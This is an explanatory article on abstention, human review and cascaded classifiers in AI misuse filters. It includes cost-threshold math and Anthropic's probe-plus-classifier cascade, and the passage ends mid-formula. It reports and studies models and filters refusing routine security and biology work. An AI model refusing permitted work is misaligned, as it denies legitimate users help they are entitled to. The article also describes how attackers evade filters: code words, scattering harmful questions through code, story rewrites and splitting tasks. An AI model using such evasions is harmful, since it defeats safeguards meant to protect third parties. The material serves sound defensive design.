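# Abstention and human review in AI misuse filters

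## What a misuse filter decides and how it can be wrong

A misuse filter is software that an AI provider adds to a language model to keep people from using it for weapons development, cyberattacks, planned violence and similar ends. It evaluates exchanges, meaning a user's request together with the model's answer, in the context of the conversation. Most exchanges are plainly harmless and a few are plainly harmful. But a professional and a criminal might type some requests in the same words, and for those a filter needs an option besides answering or refusing.

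Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes all computer security capabilities as dual use, meaning that the same skill can serve defence or attack. For its Fable 5 model, it therefore sorts cyber requests into four groups, each with its own response. SecurityBrief UK lists the groups as prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The two middle groups are for requests that don't fit a plain yes or no.

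### One question on its way through

In an invented example, a user writes that she looks after her company's file server. She names a flaw that the vendor has already announced and asks for a short program to test whether an attacker could use it against her machine. Security people call this exploit validation. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* says that every user can get help with secure code review, patching and finding flaws in their own code, but that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation. They may therefore interrupt her request, even though its stated purpose is defensive.

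A typical filter starts with a screen, a small classifier that runs on every exchange and produces a score, roughly an estimate of how likely the exchange is to be harmful. A threshold is a score at which the filter's treatment of the exchange changes. With a single threshold, the screen can either pass the exchange, so that the model answers as normal, or block it, which means refusing the request or stopping the answer. A second threshold creates a middle range in which the screen can abstain, or decline to give a final verdict. The filter then has to escalate the case, which means handing it to a stronger check or to a person.

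Her question gets a middling score, so the screen escalates it to a stronger check, usually a larger model that is given more of the conversation. That model may detect that she pasted her own server's settings an hour ago, or that she asked how to keep the server's owner from noticing. Social media platforms use the same arrangement for abusive posts. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) explains that a large reasoning model is often too slow and expensive to run on every post, so platforms keep it for grey-area cases, such as sarcasm, that smaller models misclassify.

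The next step is to act on the request, and the options go beyond passing or blocking it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes response steering, in which the provider can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that guides the model's behavior, if a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware. Another option is fallback, where a less capable model answers the flagged request. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* describes a manual version, in which the user continues the conversation with the older Sonnet 4.

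Helton's blog post, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes his own experience as a user after a single flag. Anthropic's coding tool refused his request, and the error message linked to a form for security professionals and suggested an older model in case the refusals continued. A few days after he registered, Anthropic approved him for dual-use security work, which changed what his account could do.

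A person may then read the exchange, and the provider may restrict the account, close it or (as with Helton) loosen the filter for it. Even then, the provider may still not be certain of the user's purpose. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, relaying The New York Times, reports that Anthropic cut off several users whose activity looked close to bioweapons work without knowing whether they were trying to develop a pathogen.

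### Before the answer and after it

The screen, the stronger check and the action on the request can all happen before the user has the full answer. Human review and account action mostly happen hours or days later. This is the most important difference between the steps, because only a check that finishes before the answer goes out can prevent that answer.

Even after the model has answered, a reviewer can close the account to prevent further answers, and the provider can learn from the review where its automatic checks go wrong. A late review may still be early enough if the user needs weeks of help with a long project, but it comes too late if a single answer carries most of the danger.

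A provider could hold a request until a person has looked at it, but few users would wait, and the volumes described below rule this out for all but a small fraction of traffic.

### The two errors

A filter can let a harmful exchange through, which is called a false pass or false negative. It can also refuse or downgrade a harmless one, which is a false block or false positive. If the server administrator is honest, giving her a weaker model's answer is also a mistake, though a smaller one than refusing her.

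False blocks are easier to notice than false passes because users complain about them. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which relays reporting by The Register, counts over 30 reports on Claude Code's GitHub pages in April 2026 from users who had received policy-violation notices for seemingly benign content, including material from cybersecurity courses and prompts that were merely in Russian. These reports are weak evidence of the rate of false blocks, since nobody outside the company knows how many harmless requests went through or how many annoyed users never complained. The rate of false passes is even harder to estimate, because someone who has just obtained help with an attack has no reason to report it.

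Some of these errors are unavoidable for any classifier. If the administrator and a thief send the same words, a classifier given only those words must treat them alike, however large the model. It can only estimate what proportion of the people who send such a request mean harm. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that divide decisions between people and machines, distinguishes ambiguous cases, which lie near the boundary between two classes, from novel ones, which look unlike anything in the training data. Both are good reasons to abstain, but they call for different help. A more capable model may make sense of a novel request, but it cannot work out from an ambiguous one who is asking, so the next stage needs information the first lacked, such as the user's history or verified employer.

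### Why most flags are wrong

Harmful exchanges are also rare, and this shapes a filter's design more than anything else. In an invented example used through the rest of this discussion, a provider handles 100 million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The base rate, the share of all exchanges that are harmful, is 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

Now give the provider a single check that looks excellent on paper. Its recall, the share of harmful exchanges that it catches, is 99%. It wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless traffic. One day's results (all invented) look like this:

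| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful exchanges | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless exchanges | 99,999 | 99,899,001 | 99,999,000 |
| All exchanges | 100,989 | 99,899,011 | 100,000,000 |

The check flags about 101,000 exchanges, of which 990 are harmful. Its precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, is just under 1%. If the provider blocks everything the check flags, it refuses about a hundred harmless requests for each harmful one it stops.

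The same result follows from a general formula. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of harmless traffic that the check flags. Then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is tiny too. Better recall barely helps, since a check that caught all 1,000 harmful exchanges would still have a precision of about 1%. To raise precision to 50% at the same recall, the provider would have to cut *f* from one harmless exchange in a thousand to about one in 101,000. Classifiers do improve, but a hundredfold cut in mistakes on harmless exchanges, with no loss of recall, would be hard to achieve in a check that must also be cheap enough to run on everything.

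Accuracy, the share of all exchanges that a check gets right, is useless here. The check in the table is right 99.9% of the time, but a filter that passed everything, and so stopped nobody, would be right 99.999% of the time.

A flagged exchange is still nearly a thousand times more likely to be harmful than a random one, with a chance of about one in 100 rather than one in 100,000. That is a very good reason to check it again, though a weak reason to refuse the user. Abstention lets the screen escalate its 101,000 flags to a second check instead of blocking them. The roughly 100,000 mistaken flags are then not yet false blocks, and the second check may clear most of them before any user notices. Because the screen escalates only 0.1% of traffic, a second check that costs a hundred times as much per exchange adds only about a tenth to the cost of screening.

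The ten harmful exchanges in the "not flagged" column, however, were never escalated, so a better check at the next stage would not catch them.

### Where the idea comes from

The option to abstain is much older than language models. Chow's *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) dealt with machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on bank cheques and similar documents. Smudged print made some characters ambiguous, so the machine could reject a character instead of identifying it. Chow set a higher penalty for a rejection than for a correct reading, and a higher one still for a misreading, usually much higher because undetected errors were the main worry. The penalty could also vary between misreadings, since taking a four for an asterisk may do less damage than taking it for a nine. For each character, the machine chose the decision with the lowest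 expected penalty. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out how the error rate falls as the rejection rate rises under the best possible rule. Both papers assume that the true probabilities are known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, as a misuse classifier's surely do.

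El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, used the name selective classification for the same idea and described it in terms of coverage (the share of cases the classifier decides) and risk (its average loss on those cases). They also asked when a classifier can avoid all errors by abstaining. One strategy is to keep every candidate rule that fits the training data and abstain whenever those rules disagree. If the set of candidates is finite, this strategy can still decide a guaranteed share of cases. For linear classifiers, which form an infinite set, they constructed a case in which the classifier must abstain on everything to be certain of making no errors.

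Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to deep networks. They pointed out that penalties like Chow's are often hard to set, such as how much to penalize an autopilot for handing back control, and let the user choose a maximum error rate instead. Their procedure searches for a confidence threshold that meets the target with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, it held error to 1% while deciding more than 78% of cases. A misuse filter can't use this guarantee unchanged. In the running example, passing everything gives an error rate of 0.001% at full coverage, which would satisfy almost any overall target, so a provider has to set separate limits for false passes and false blocks. The guarantee also assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the labelled sample, but attackers have a strong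 incentive to send cases that don't.

Neither approach takes much account of who receives the rejected case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) makes the recipient central, in a version of the problem it calls learning to defer. In that paper, "PASS" means handing the case on, the opposite of its use here. If a model is bad at spotting an unusual kind of melanoma, but the doctor who takes its difficult cases is worse, the model should make the call itself even though it is unsure. The paper replaces the fixed penalty for rejection with the recipient's loss on each case, and proves that the older approach is the special case in which that loss is constant. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), which names content moderation as an application, derives the best rule when all mistakes count equally, which is to defer when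 the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess. It also shows that training the classifier and the deferral rule together can help, because the classifier can then put its limited capacity into the cases that the expert handles badly. Its experiments used image sets, chest X-rays and a hate-speech task, partly with simulated experts, which are conditions quite different from misuse at a rate of one in 100,000. Later work cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers deferral to several experts, the division of work among them and robustness to attack.

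The condition that all mistakes count equally matters a great deal for a misuse filter. Suppose, in another invented case, that the filter gives the server administrator's question a 10% chance of being harmful, and that a reviewer would judge such questions correctly 85% of the time, whether harmful or not. The filter's best guess, "harmless", is right 90% of the time, so if all mistakes count equally, the filter should pass the question without review. But if a false block counts as a loss of 1 and a false pass as a loss of 10, the expected loss is 1.0 for passing the question, 0.9 for blocking it, and about 0.29 for sending it to the reviewer, not counting the reviewer's time.

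## Setting thresholds from the costs of false passes and false blocks

The server administrator's question had a single probability of harm and a single set of costs. A provider can find the two thresholds its filter needs by repeating the comparison for every possible probability.

### Deriving the escalation band

Let *p* be the probability that an exchange is harmful, *H* the cost of a false pass, *L* the cost of a false block and *C* the cost of a review. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right and that the user waits for the verdict. The expected costs are then:

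- *pH* for passing, which does damage only if the exchange is harmful
- (1 − *p*)*L* for blocking, which does damage only if it is harmless
- *C* for escalating, whatever the exchange turns out to be.

Escalating is cheaper than passing when *p* is above *C*/*H*, and cheaper than blocking when *p* is below 1 − *C*/*L*. The escalation band is therefore

*C*/*H* < *p* < 1 − *C*/*L*.

If both errors cost 1, the band runs from *C* to 1 − *C*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule in this form for two classes.

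If a review costs more than *HL*/(*H* + *L*), it is never worthwhile and the review band is empty. A review is worth most at *p* = *L*/(*H* + *L*), where passing and blocking have the same expected cost, *HL*/(*H* + *L*). This limit is always below *L*, because the provider can block without a review, and that never costs more than one false block. When *H* is much larger than *L*, the limit is only slightly below *L*.

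In an invented example, a false block costs 1, a false pass 10,000 and a perfect review 0.5. The review band then runs from a misuse probability of 0.00005, or one in 20,000, to 0.5. If a review costs 2 instead, the upper limit is negative, so there is no review band. The provider then uses a single threshold of about 0.0001, passing everything below it and blocking everything above it.

The table gives the expected cost of each option at four probabilities, with the cost of a review set at 0.5. The last column is for a reviewer who misses one in ten harmful cases.

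| Probability of harm | Pass | Block | Perfect review | Review that misses 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.00001 (an average exchange) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 0.0002 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.01 (a typical flag) | 100 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 900.5 |

The third row is the typical flagged request in the running example, with about one chance in 100 of being harmful. Even that small chance justifies refusal under the values assumed here, because the expected harm from passing the request is a hundred times that from blocking it. Without a second check, the provider should refuse all 101,000 flagged requests.

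### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Punzi and colleagues give the human in such a system a separate loss, since people get cases wrong too. Suppose the reviewer mistakenly releases a share *m* of the harmful cases. Escalating then costs *C* + *pmH*, and the band becomes

*C*/((1 − *m*)*H*) < *p* < (*L* − *C*)/(*L* + *mH*).

When *m* is 10%, the lower limit rises only slightly, from 0.00005 to about 0.000056, but the upper limit falls by a factor of about 1,000, from 0.5 to about 0.0005.

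In this example, a flagged request has a 1% chance of being harmful before review. If the reviewer clears it, the chance falls only to about 0.1%, because the reviewer also clears one harmful case in ten. That is still ten times the probability at which passing and blocking have the same expected cost, so the provider should refuse the request anyway, and the review has made no difference. Review would beat blocking on such flags only if the reviewer missed fewer than about one harmful case in 200.

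For the reviewer who misses 10% of harmful cases, even free reviews would raise the upper limit only to about 0.001. A more cautious reviewer might do better. One who missed one harmful case in a thousand but refused 30% of harmless ones would bring the expected cost of a typical flag to about 0.90, just under the 0.99 for blocking. A more cautious automatic second check might also do better. If it gives a graded score instead of a yes or no, the provider can release only the cases it scores as almost certainly harmless.

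### What a good fallback does to the rule

Suppose the fallback model is too weak to add any danger, but good enough that a harmless user loses only a tenth as much as from a refusal. *L* then falls from 1 to 0.1. The loss from falling back is now at most 0.1, and the loss from a review is five times that, at 0.5, so the band is empty even with a perfect reviewer. Review after the answer can still be worthwhile, but there is no longer a reason to make the user wait for it.

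Making false blocks less harmful also lowers the remaining threshold. Passing and falling back now have the same expected loss at a probability of about 0.00001, the base rate in the running example, so the provider would downgrade every exchange that looked more suspicious than average.

This depends on the weaker model being harmless. If it did 1% as much damage as the stronger one, falling back to it on a typical flag would cost about 1.1, which is more than refusing. Fallback would then have the lowest cost only up to a probability of about 0.004, and above that a perfect review would again be worthwhile.

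### The error weights at Google DeepMind

The ratio of 10,000 is invented, but it is close to what one published set of weights implies. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it guards. The team chose each probe's threshold to minimize a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

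Read as prices, these weights look backwards, as if a false alarm were ten times as bad as a missed attack. But they multiply rates, and a percentage point of all harmless traffic is a far larger number of requests than a percentage point of all attacks. With a base rate of *b*, minimizing the weighted rates amounts to minimizing total cost if

*bH* : (1 − *b*)*L* = 5 : 50, or *H*/*L* = 0.1 × (1 − *b*)/*b*.

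If one request in 100,000 is an attack, a miss is about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio would be about 100 at one in 1,000, and about 100,000 at one in a million. Kramár and colleagues give no base rate, so these ratios are inferred from assumed rates. They cite the rarity of attacks as a reason for their weights, although they write "true negatives" where they evidently mean attacks.

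The weight of 2 affected only the final scoring, not the thresholds, because the data used to set the thresholds contained no harmless security questions. The weight does not necessarily put a low value on a security worker's time. If harmless security questions make up about 4% of harmless traffic, the weights of 2 and 50 count each false alarm equally. If the questions are rarer than that, a false alarm on one of them counts for more.

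These weights didn't come from an estimate of harm. The weight on misses was originally 1, which at the same base rate implies a ratio of about 2,000, and the team raised it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. For the probe they selected for further experiments, the change cut misses on short attack prompts from 16.7% to 8.6%. It also raised false alarms on ordinary coding requests from 0.2% to 0.7%. (The weights also decided which of 100 trained copies of the probe the team kept, so the threshold isn't the only thing that changed.)

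If those rates held in the running example, the provider would get about 490,000 more false alarms a day and catch 81 more attacks, or roughly 6,000 false alarms for each extra attack. That would be worthwhile if the provider considered a missed attack 10,000 times as bad as a false block, but not if it considered it only 2,000 times as bad. Not every false alarm has to become a false block, though, because the paper also tests a cascade that refers uncertain cases to a larger model.

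### What a false pass costs

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) breaks the cost of helping an attacker into two factors. The first is the harm the attack would do, including how far it could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. The second is how much the answer raises the attack's chance of success, which depends on how much of the work the model does and how much expertise the attacker would otherwise need.

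One of their examples starts with a request to scan a private codebase for common web vulnerabilities. They rate the model's contribution to an attack as minimal. The contribution becomes meaningful if the user also asks for a program that exploits whatever the scan finds. If the user then asks the model to find targets and run the program against them, the model's contribution is nearly the whole attack. A filter that estimates harm by subject would give all three requests the same estimate and get at least two wrong. By the same reasoning, passing an alarming request can do little harm if an internet search would serve the attacker equally well.

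The same cost for a false pass can reflect very different combinations of damage and added probability. Suppose, using invented amounts, that a false block costs $100, about an hour of a professional's time. A ratio of 10,000 then puts the cost of a false pass at $1 million. That is the added expected damage if an answer adds ten percentage points to the chance that an attack succeeds and does $10 million of damage, or if it adds one in 100,000 to the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The first estimate could at least be checked against past attacks, while the second is mostly guesswork.

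Linder and colleagues also consider how often legitimate users make a given request. In the rule above, this frequency should affect only the probability, *p*. A request that defenders rarely make is more likely to come from an attacker, so *p* goes up, but *H*, the harm of answering an attacker, stays the same. A provider that adjusted both *p* and *H* would count the same fact twice.

### What a false block costs defenders

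The clearest recent case comes from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in by autonomous AI agents in July. The responders wanted to use language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The responders instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Fortune (2026) also reported the lockout, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable as the models that refused.

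It is hard to say how much harm this false block did. Bianco (2026) writes in *The safety penalty* that the switch delayed the response, but Hugging Face gives no figure for the delay and adds that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Bianco works for Cisco Talos, the research arm of a security vendor, and his main point is that most organizations couldn't have switched so quickly.

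He also argues that the filter hinders only defenders, because attackers can choose an open-weight model that doesn't refuse them. If he is right that these models have closed most of the gap with hosted ones, a hosted model adds less to an attack and *H* should be lower. But *L* should also be lower for any defender who can run the same open-weight models. His argument is strongest for defenders who can't run them, and for attackers who would gain little from the better hosted model.

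Hugging Face's experience is also a reason not to use the same *L* for everyone. If a refusal during a live breach costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the probability of harm at which passing and blocking have the same expected cost rises from 0.0001 to about 0.01. The provider should then pass some requests from a known incident responder that it would refuse from a stranger, even when the probability of harm is the same.

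In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts that students had written while defending live systems in a US college competition, and found refusals in 12.2% of the conversations. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weak points before an attack), 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for log analysis. These figures are a poor guide to filters in 2026 because the models date from 2024 and the count includes vague answers as well as outright refusals. They also mostly reflect refusals by the models themselves rather than blocks by a separate filter.

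More surprisingly, prompts that claimed authorization were refused more often. Those in which students said they were on the defending team, or gave a similar justification, were refused 21.8% of the time, against 11.6% for the rest. When the researchers removed the justification from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. Giving such claims little weight is sensible because an attacker can make them too, but treating them as a sign of guilt is harder to defend when all these users were honest.

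### What a false block costs biologists

Biologists run into the same problem, with newer models too. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent on 61 routine tasks from published research and 46 invented tasks that hide a biological hazard in an attached file. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous tasks. Most refusals came from the providers' filters. For instance, GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%.

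For the rule, this is worse than a badly placed threshold. If a filter flags harmless tasks more often than harmful ones, a flag should lower the estimate of *p*, and no threshold can fix that. However, the test was hard for the filters because its hazardous tasks avoided obvious warning words, while many of the routine ones were full of them. Real traffic won't be divided so neatly. The team, whose named affiliations are mostly with two biotech companies, also says the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe.

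*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) kept the wording of protein-design tasks nearly constant and changed the target protein, which ranged from harmless human proteins to toxins and proteins from dangerous pathogens. Across 19 models, refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Models that refused more often were not necessarily better at telling the targets apart. Grok 4.20 separated the risk levels best but ranked only seventh in refusal rate, while Claude Opus 4.7 separated them much less well than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest targets. The risk levels describe the protein, not the user, so a high score doesn't prove that a model would stop an attacker. Weidener, Brkić and their colleagues all work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and may, like Wintermute's team, have an interest in fewer refusals.

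Weidener and colleagues also point out that one refusal can stop an automated research pipeline. If each of 20 steps had a hypothetical 5% chance of refusal, about 36% of runs would finish. The harm from a false block then includes the loss of all the work that depended on the refused step.

Better filters can make it easier to decide how many false blocks to accept for each harmful answer prevented. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), the general-purpose filter Llama-Guard-3-8B cut Gemini's rate of harmful biology answers from 50.7% to 7.4%, but refused 11.3% of 300 harmless prompts about proteins. BioSafe-Guard, a filter built for biology, refused 1.0% of those prompts and cut the rate of harmful answers to at most 0.5%. If one biology request in 100,000 were harmful and these rates held, the first filter would refuse about 26,000 harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevented,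 and the second about 2,000. If preventing one harmful answer justifies refusing up to 10,000 harmless requests, only the second filter is worth running. *BioTIER* (2026) makes a related argument for refusing narrowly chosen biological content instead of broad categories.

### Uncertain probabilities and disputed prices

The rule requires a probability, but a classifier produces a score. A score of 0.01 doesn't necessarily mean that one in 100 such exchanges is harmful. The provider needs accurate probabilities only near the thresholds, because an exchange well above the upper threshold gets the same treatment whether its true probability of being harmful is 0.88 or 0.96.

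That helps little at a lower limit of 0.00005, because a provider would have to label about 200,000 exchanges at that probability to find even ten harmful ones. Alternatively, the provider can set thresholds without treating the scores as probabilities. It tries every pair of thresholds on labelled exchanges, measures the errors each pair produces and keeps the pair with the lowest total cost. DeepMind's procedure does the same with a single threshold. The method still requires costs, a base rate and labelled data that resemble live traffic.

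People will also disagree about these costs. Wintermute and colleagues take the spread of refusal rates between providers as a sign that there is no consensus on how much research value to trade for safety. Suppose one adviser considers a false pass as bad as 1,000 false blocks, and another considers it as bad as 100,000. If review has a cost of 0.5 false blocks and the reviewer misses 10% of harmful cases, the first adviser would send an exchange to review when its probability of being harmful is between about 0.0006 and 0.005. The second would do so between about 0.000006 and 0.00005. These ranges don't overlap, so the two advisers would never both send the same exchange to review.

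The advisers would still agree on many cases. Without a reviewer, both would block a typical flag and pass an exchange with a one in ten million chance of being harmful. *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming* (2025) derives a rule for a decision-maker who wants to limit the worst-case regret. Under certain conditions on the costs, the decision-maker should abstain only when the evidence leaves open which action has the lower cost. Applied to prices, this rule would reserve review for the cases on which the advisers differ, provided the reviewer is good enough to settle them. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) doesn't use prices and instead limits the share of each class on which the classifier may abstain. Someone still has to choose those limits, and the choice implies a view about costs.

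### Rare catastrophes and attackers who adapt

Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of cyberattacks accounts for much of the total harm. Suppose that one false pass in 10,000 leads to a loss of 100 million and the others do no damage. The average cost of a false pass is then 10,000. But a provider with ten false passes a day would probably go a year without such a loss, and an estimate based on that year's records would put the average cost at zero.

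Weighting every false pass by the worst case doesn't work either. If a false pass counts as 100 million times as bad as a false block, the provider should block any exchange with more than a one in 100 million chance of being harmful. The unflagged exchanges in the running example are ten times more likely than that to be harmful, so the provider would have to refuse everything. Setting a different weight for each subject helps, since few users ask about the most dangerous ones. A provider could also put a hard limit on one kind of error. Kramár and colleagues sometimes used a metric with hard cutoffs for false alarms but found its sudden jumps too confusing.

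Attackers create a different problem because they can change the probabilities. Suppose that half of the 1,000 harmful exchanges in the running example come from people who have learned to disguise their requests as ordinary ones. False passes then rise from 10 to about 505 a day, and their total cost rises about fiftyfold. But the chance of harm in each of the nearly 100 million unflagged exchanges is only about one in 200,000, which is below the lower limit of the band. Under the rule, the provider should still pass each of them, even if it knows all this. Because changing the threshold cannot separate the disguised requests from ordinary ones, the provider needs a check that can tell them apart.

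Disguising an attack appears to help it get past a filter. DeepMind's selected probe missed 8.6% of the short attack prompts but 42.5% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. An attacker can also split a task into pieces. If 20 harmless-looking requests together do 10,000 units of damage, each accounts for only 500, and the probability of misuse at which the provider should block a request rises from about 0.0001 to 0.002. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as a case where minor requests added up to a serious attack. They conclude that a provider must also track the combined effect of a series of requests.

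## Arranging automatic checks in stages

Telling a disguised attack from an ordinary request usually takes a large model, and Kramár and colleagues estimate that a monitor as capable as the model it guards could double the cost of an answer. A cascade avoids most of that cost by running a check that needs little compute on all traffic, and one that needs much more only on what the first check escalates. The designer has to choose carefully which verdicts the first check may give alone, because no later stage will correct them.

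### Two designs

In a flag-only cascade, stage one can pass an exchange or escalate it, but it can't block it. Stage two gives the final verdict on whatever it receives, so the filter blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. If stage one catches a share *r*₁ of all harmful exchanges, and stage two catches a share *r*₂ of the harmful ones that reach it, then

overall recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂.

False alarm rates multiply in the same way, so two mediocre checks together can clear most harmless traffic, which is the purpose of the design. But because recall multiplies too, overall recall can't rise above *r*₁, however good stage two is. The formula also requires the provider to measure *r*₂ on exchanges that stage one escalated, since recall on another test set may be quite different.

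In a two-threshold cascade, stage one can also block, and it escalates only the band of scores between its thresholds. If stage one blocks a share *d* of harmful exchanges outright and escalates a share *e*, then

overall recall = *d* + *e* × *r*₂.

If stage one blocks the most suspicious exchanges itself, stage two can't release them by mistake, but it also can't release a harmless exchange that stage one has blocked. Whether or not stage one can block exchanges, its decision to pass one is final.

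### The running example with two stages

Suppose the provider in the running example, with its invented 100 million exchanges a day, builds a flag-only cascade. Stage one catches 99% of harmful exchanges and escalates 5% of harmless ones. Stage two catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and flags 1% of the harmless remainder. One day's results (all invented) are:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
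|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Escalated by stage one | 990 | 4,999,950 | 5,000,940 |
| Flagged by stage two | about 940 | about 50,000 | about 51,000 |

Overall recall is 94%. Of the roughly 51,000 flags, 940 are correct, a precision of 1.8%. If stage two costs 100 times as much per exchange as stage one, the cascade costs six times as much as stage one alone, while running stage two on everything would cost 100 times as much.

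The precision follows from a rule for automated security testing that Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) derive in *Agentic Security*. Each check has a likelihood ratio, the rate at which it flags harmful cases divided by the rate at which it flags harmless ones, and the likelihood ratio of a two-stage cascade is the product of the two. Here the ratios are about 20 and 95, so the cascade's ratio of about 1,900 raises the odds that an exchange is harmful from 1:100,000 to about 1:53.

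The single check in the earlier version of the example caught 990 harmful exchanges with 101,000 flags. The cascade halves the flags but misses about 50 more attacks, so it is the worse choice if a false pass is 10,000 times as bad as a false block. But the single check wrongly flagged only one harmless exchange in a thousand, which is hard to achieve with so little compute that the check can run on all traffic. Stage one wrongly flags 50 times as many, and a provider that blocked on stage one alone would refuse 5 million harmless requests a day. Adding stage two is worthwhile at a ratio of 10,000, because it removes 99% of those false blocks and misses about 50 attacks, or one for every 100,000 harmless users it lets through.

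The same ratio suggests a more cautious stage two. Suppose a lower threshold let it catch 99% of the harmful exchanges it receives but also made it flag 5% of the harmless ones. Misses would fall from about 60 to 20 a day, and false flags would rise from 50,000 to 250,000. Measured in false blocks, the total daily loss would drop from about 645,000 to 449,000.

In this example, even a provider with unlimited computing power would be wrong to run stage two on everything. The 95 million exchanges that stage one passes contain only ten harmful ones. If stage two flagged 1% of this traffic too, it would add about 950,000 false flags to catch nine or ten attacks, or about 100,000 for each attack caught. The real rate would probably be lower on plainly harmless requests, but it would have to be ten times lower to break even. Stage one therefore saves money and also protects most users from stage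 two's mistakes.

The same calculation applies to outright blocking. Suppose stage one gives its highest scores to 400 harmful exchanges and 10,000 harmless ones. Blocking all of them without a second check would catch the 20 attacks that stage two would have missed, but it would also block the 9,900 harmless users that stage two would have cleared. That is about 500 false blocks for each extra attack caught, which is acceptable if a miss is considered 10,000 times as bad as a false block, but not if it is considered 100 times as bad. A provider that gives misses moderate weight should therefore prefer the flag-only design, unless its first stage is very accurate at its highest scores.

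### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what its models may and may not help with. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company rebuilt these filters as a cascade to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons work.

The previous generation used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Attackers exploited this separation in two ways. They scattered a harmful question through a long piece of code and had the model reassemble it, or they had the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, which looked harmless to a classifier without access to the question. These tricks also made the model less useful. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard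 science test from 74% to 32% and 49%, but the difference between them suggests that a better disguise might reduce accuracy less.

To close the gap, the team used a single exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first and then updates the score as the answer is generated, reading the answer in the context of the prompt. This increased the filter's compute use by half, because a larger model now had to read the answers.

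The team's first cascade put a smaller classifier, which cost about a third as much to run, in front of the exchange classifier. The smaller classifier escalated about 10% of traffic, and total cost fell by a factor of 5.4. More than half of that improvement came from switching the exchange classifier to a newer model, which cut costs threefold by itself. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost because it ran on all traffic, while the exchange classifier ran on only a tenth of it. Escalating less would therefore have saved little, so the team needed a cheaper first stage.

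They found one in a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of internal activations that the guarded model already computes. For an open model of similar design, they estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while a small separate classifier needs 8 billion.

The probe was harder to train than to run because it has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but the training labels describe whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may open with the same words as a harmless one, and ordinary training would push the score for that shared opening towards 50%. The team instead gave the most weight to the points at which the probe was most confident of harm, so that a low score on a harmless opening carried almost no penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens to keep a single odd word from triggering a flag. On a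 fixed set of past attacks, probes trained without these changes missed more.

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange during the answer and escalates those above a threshold to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is then

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score,

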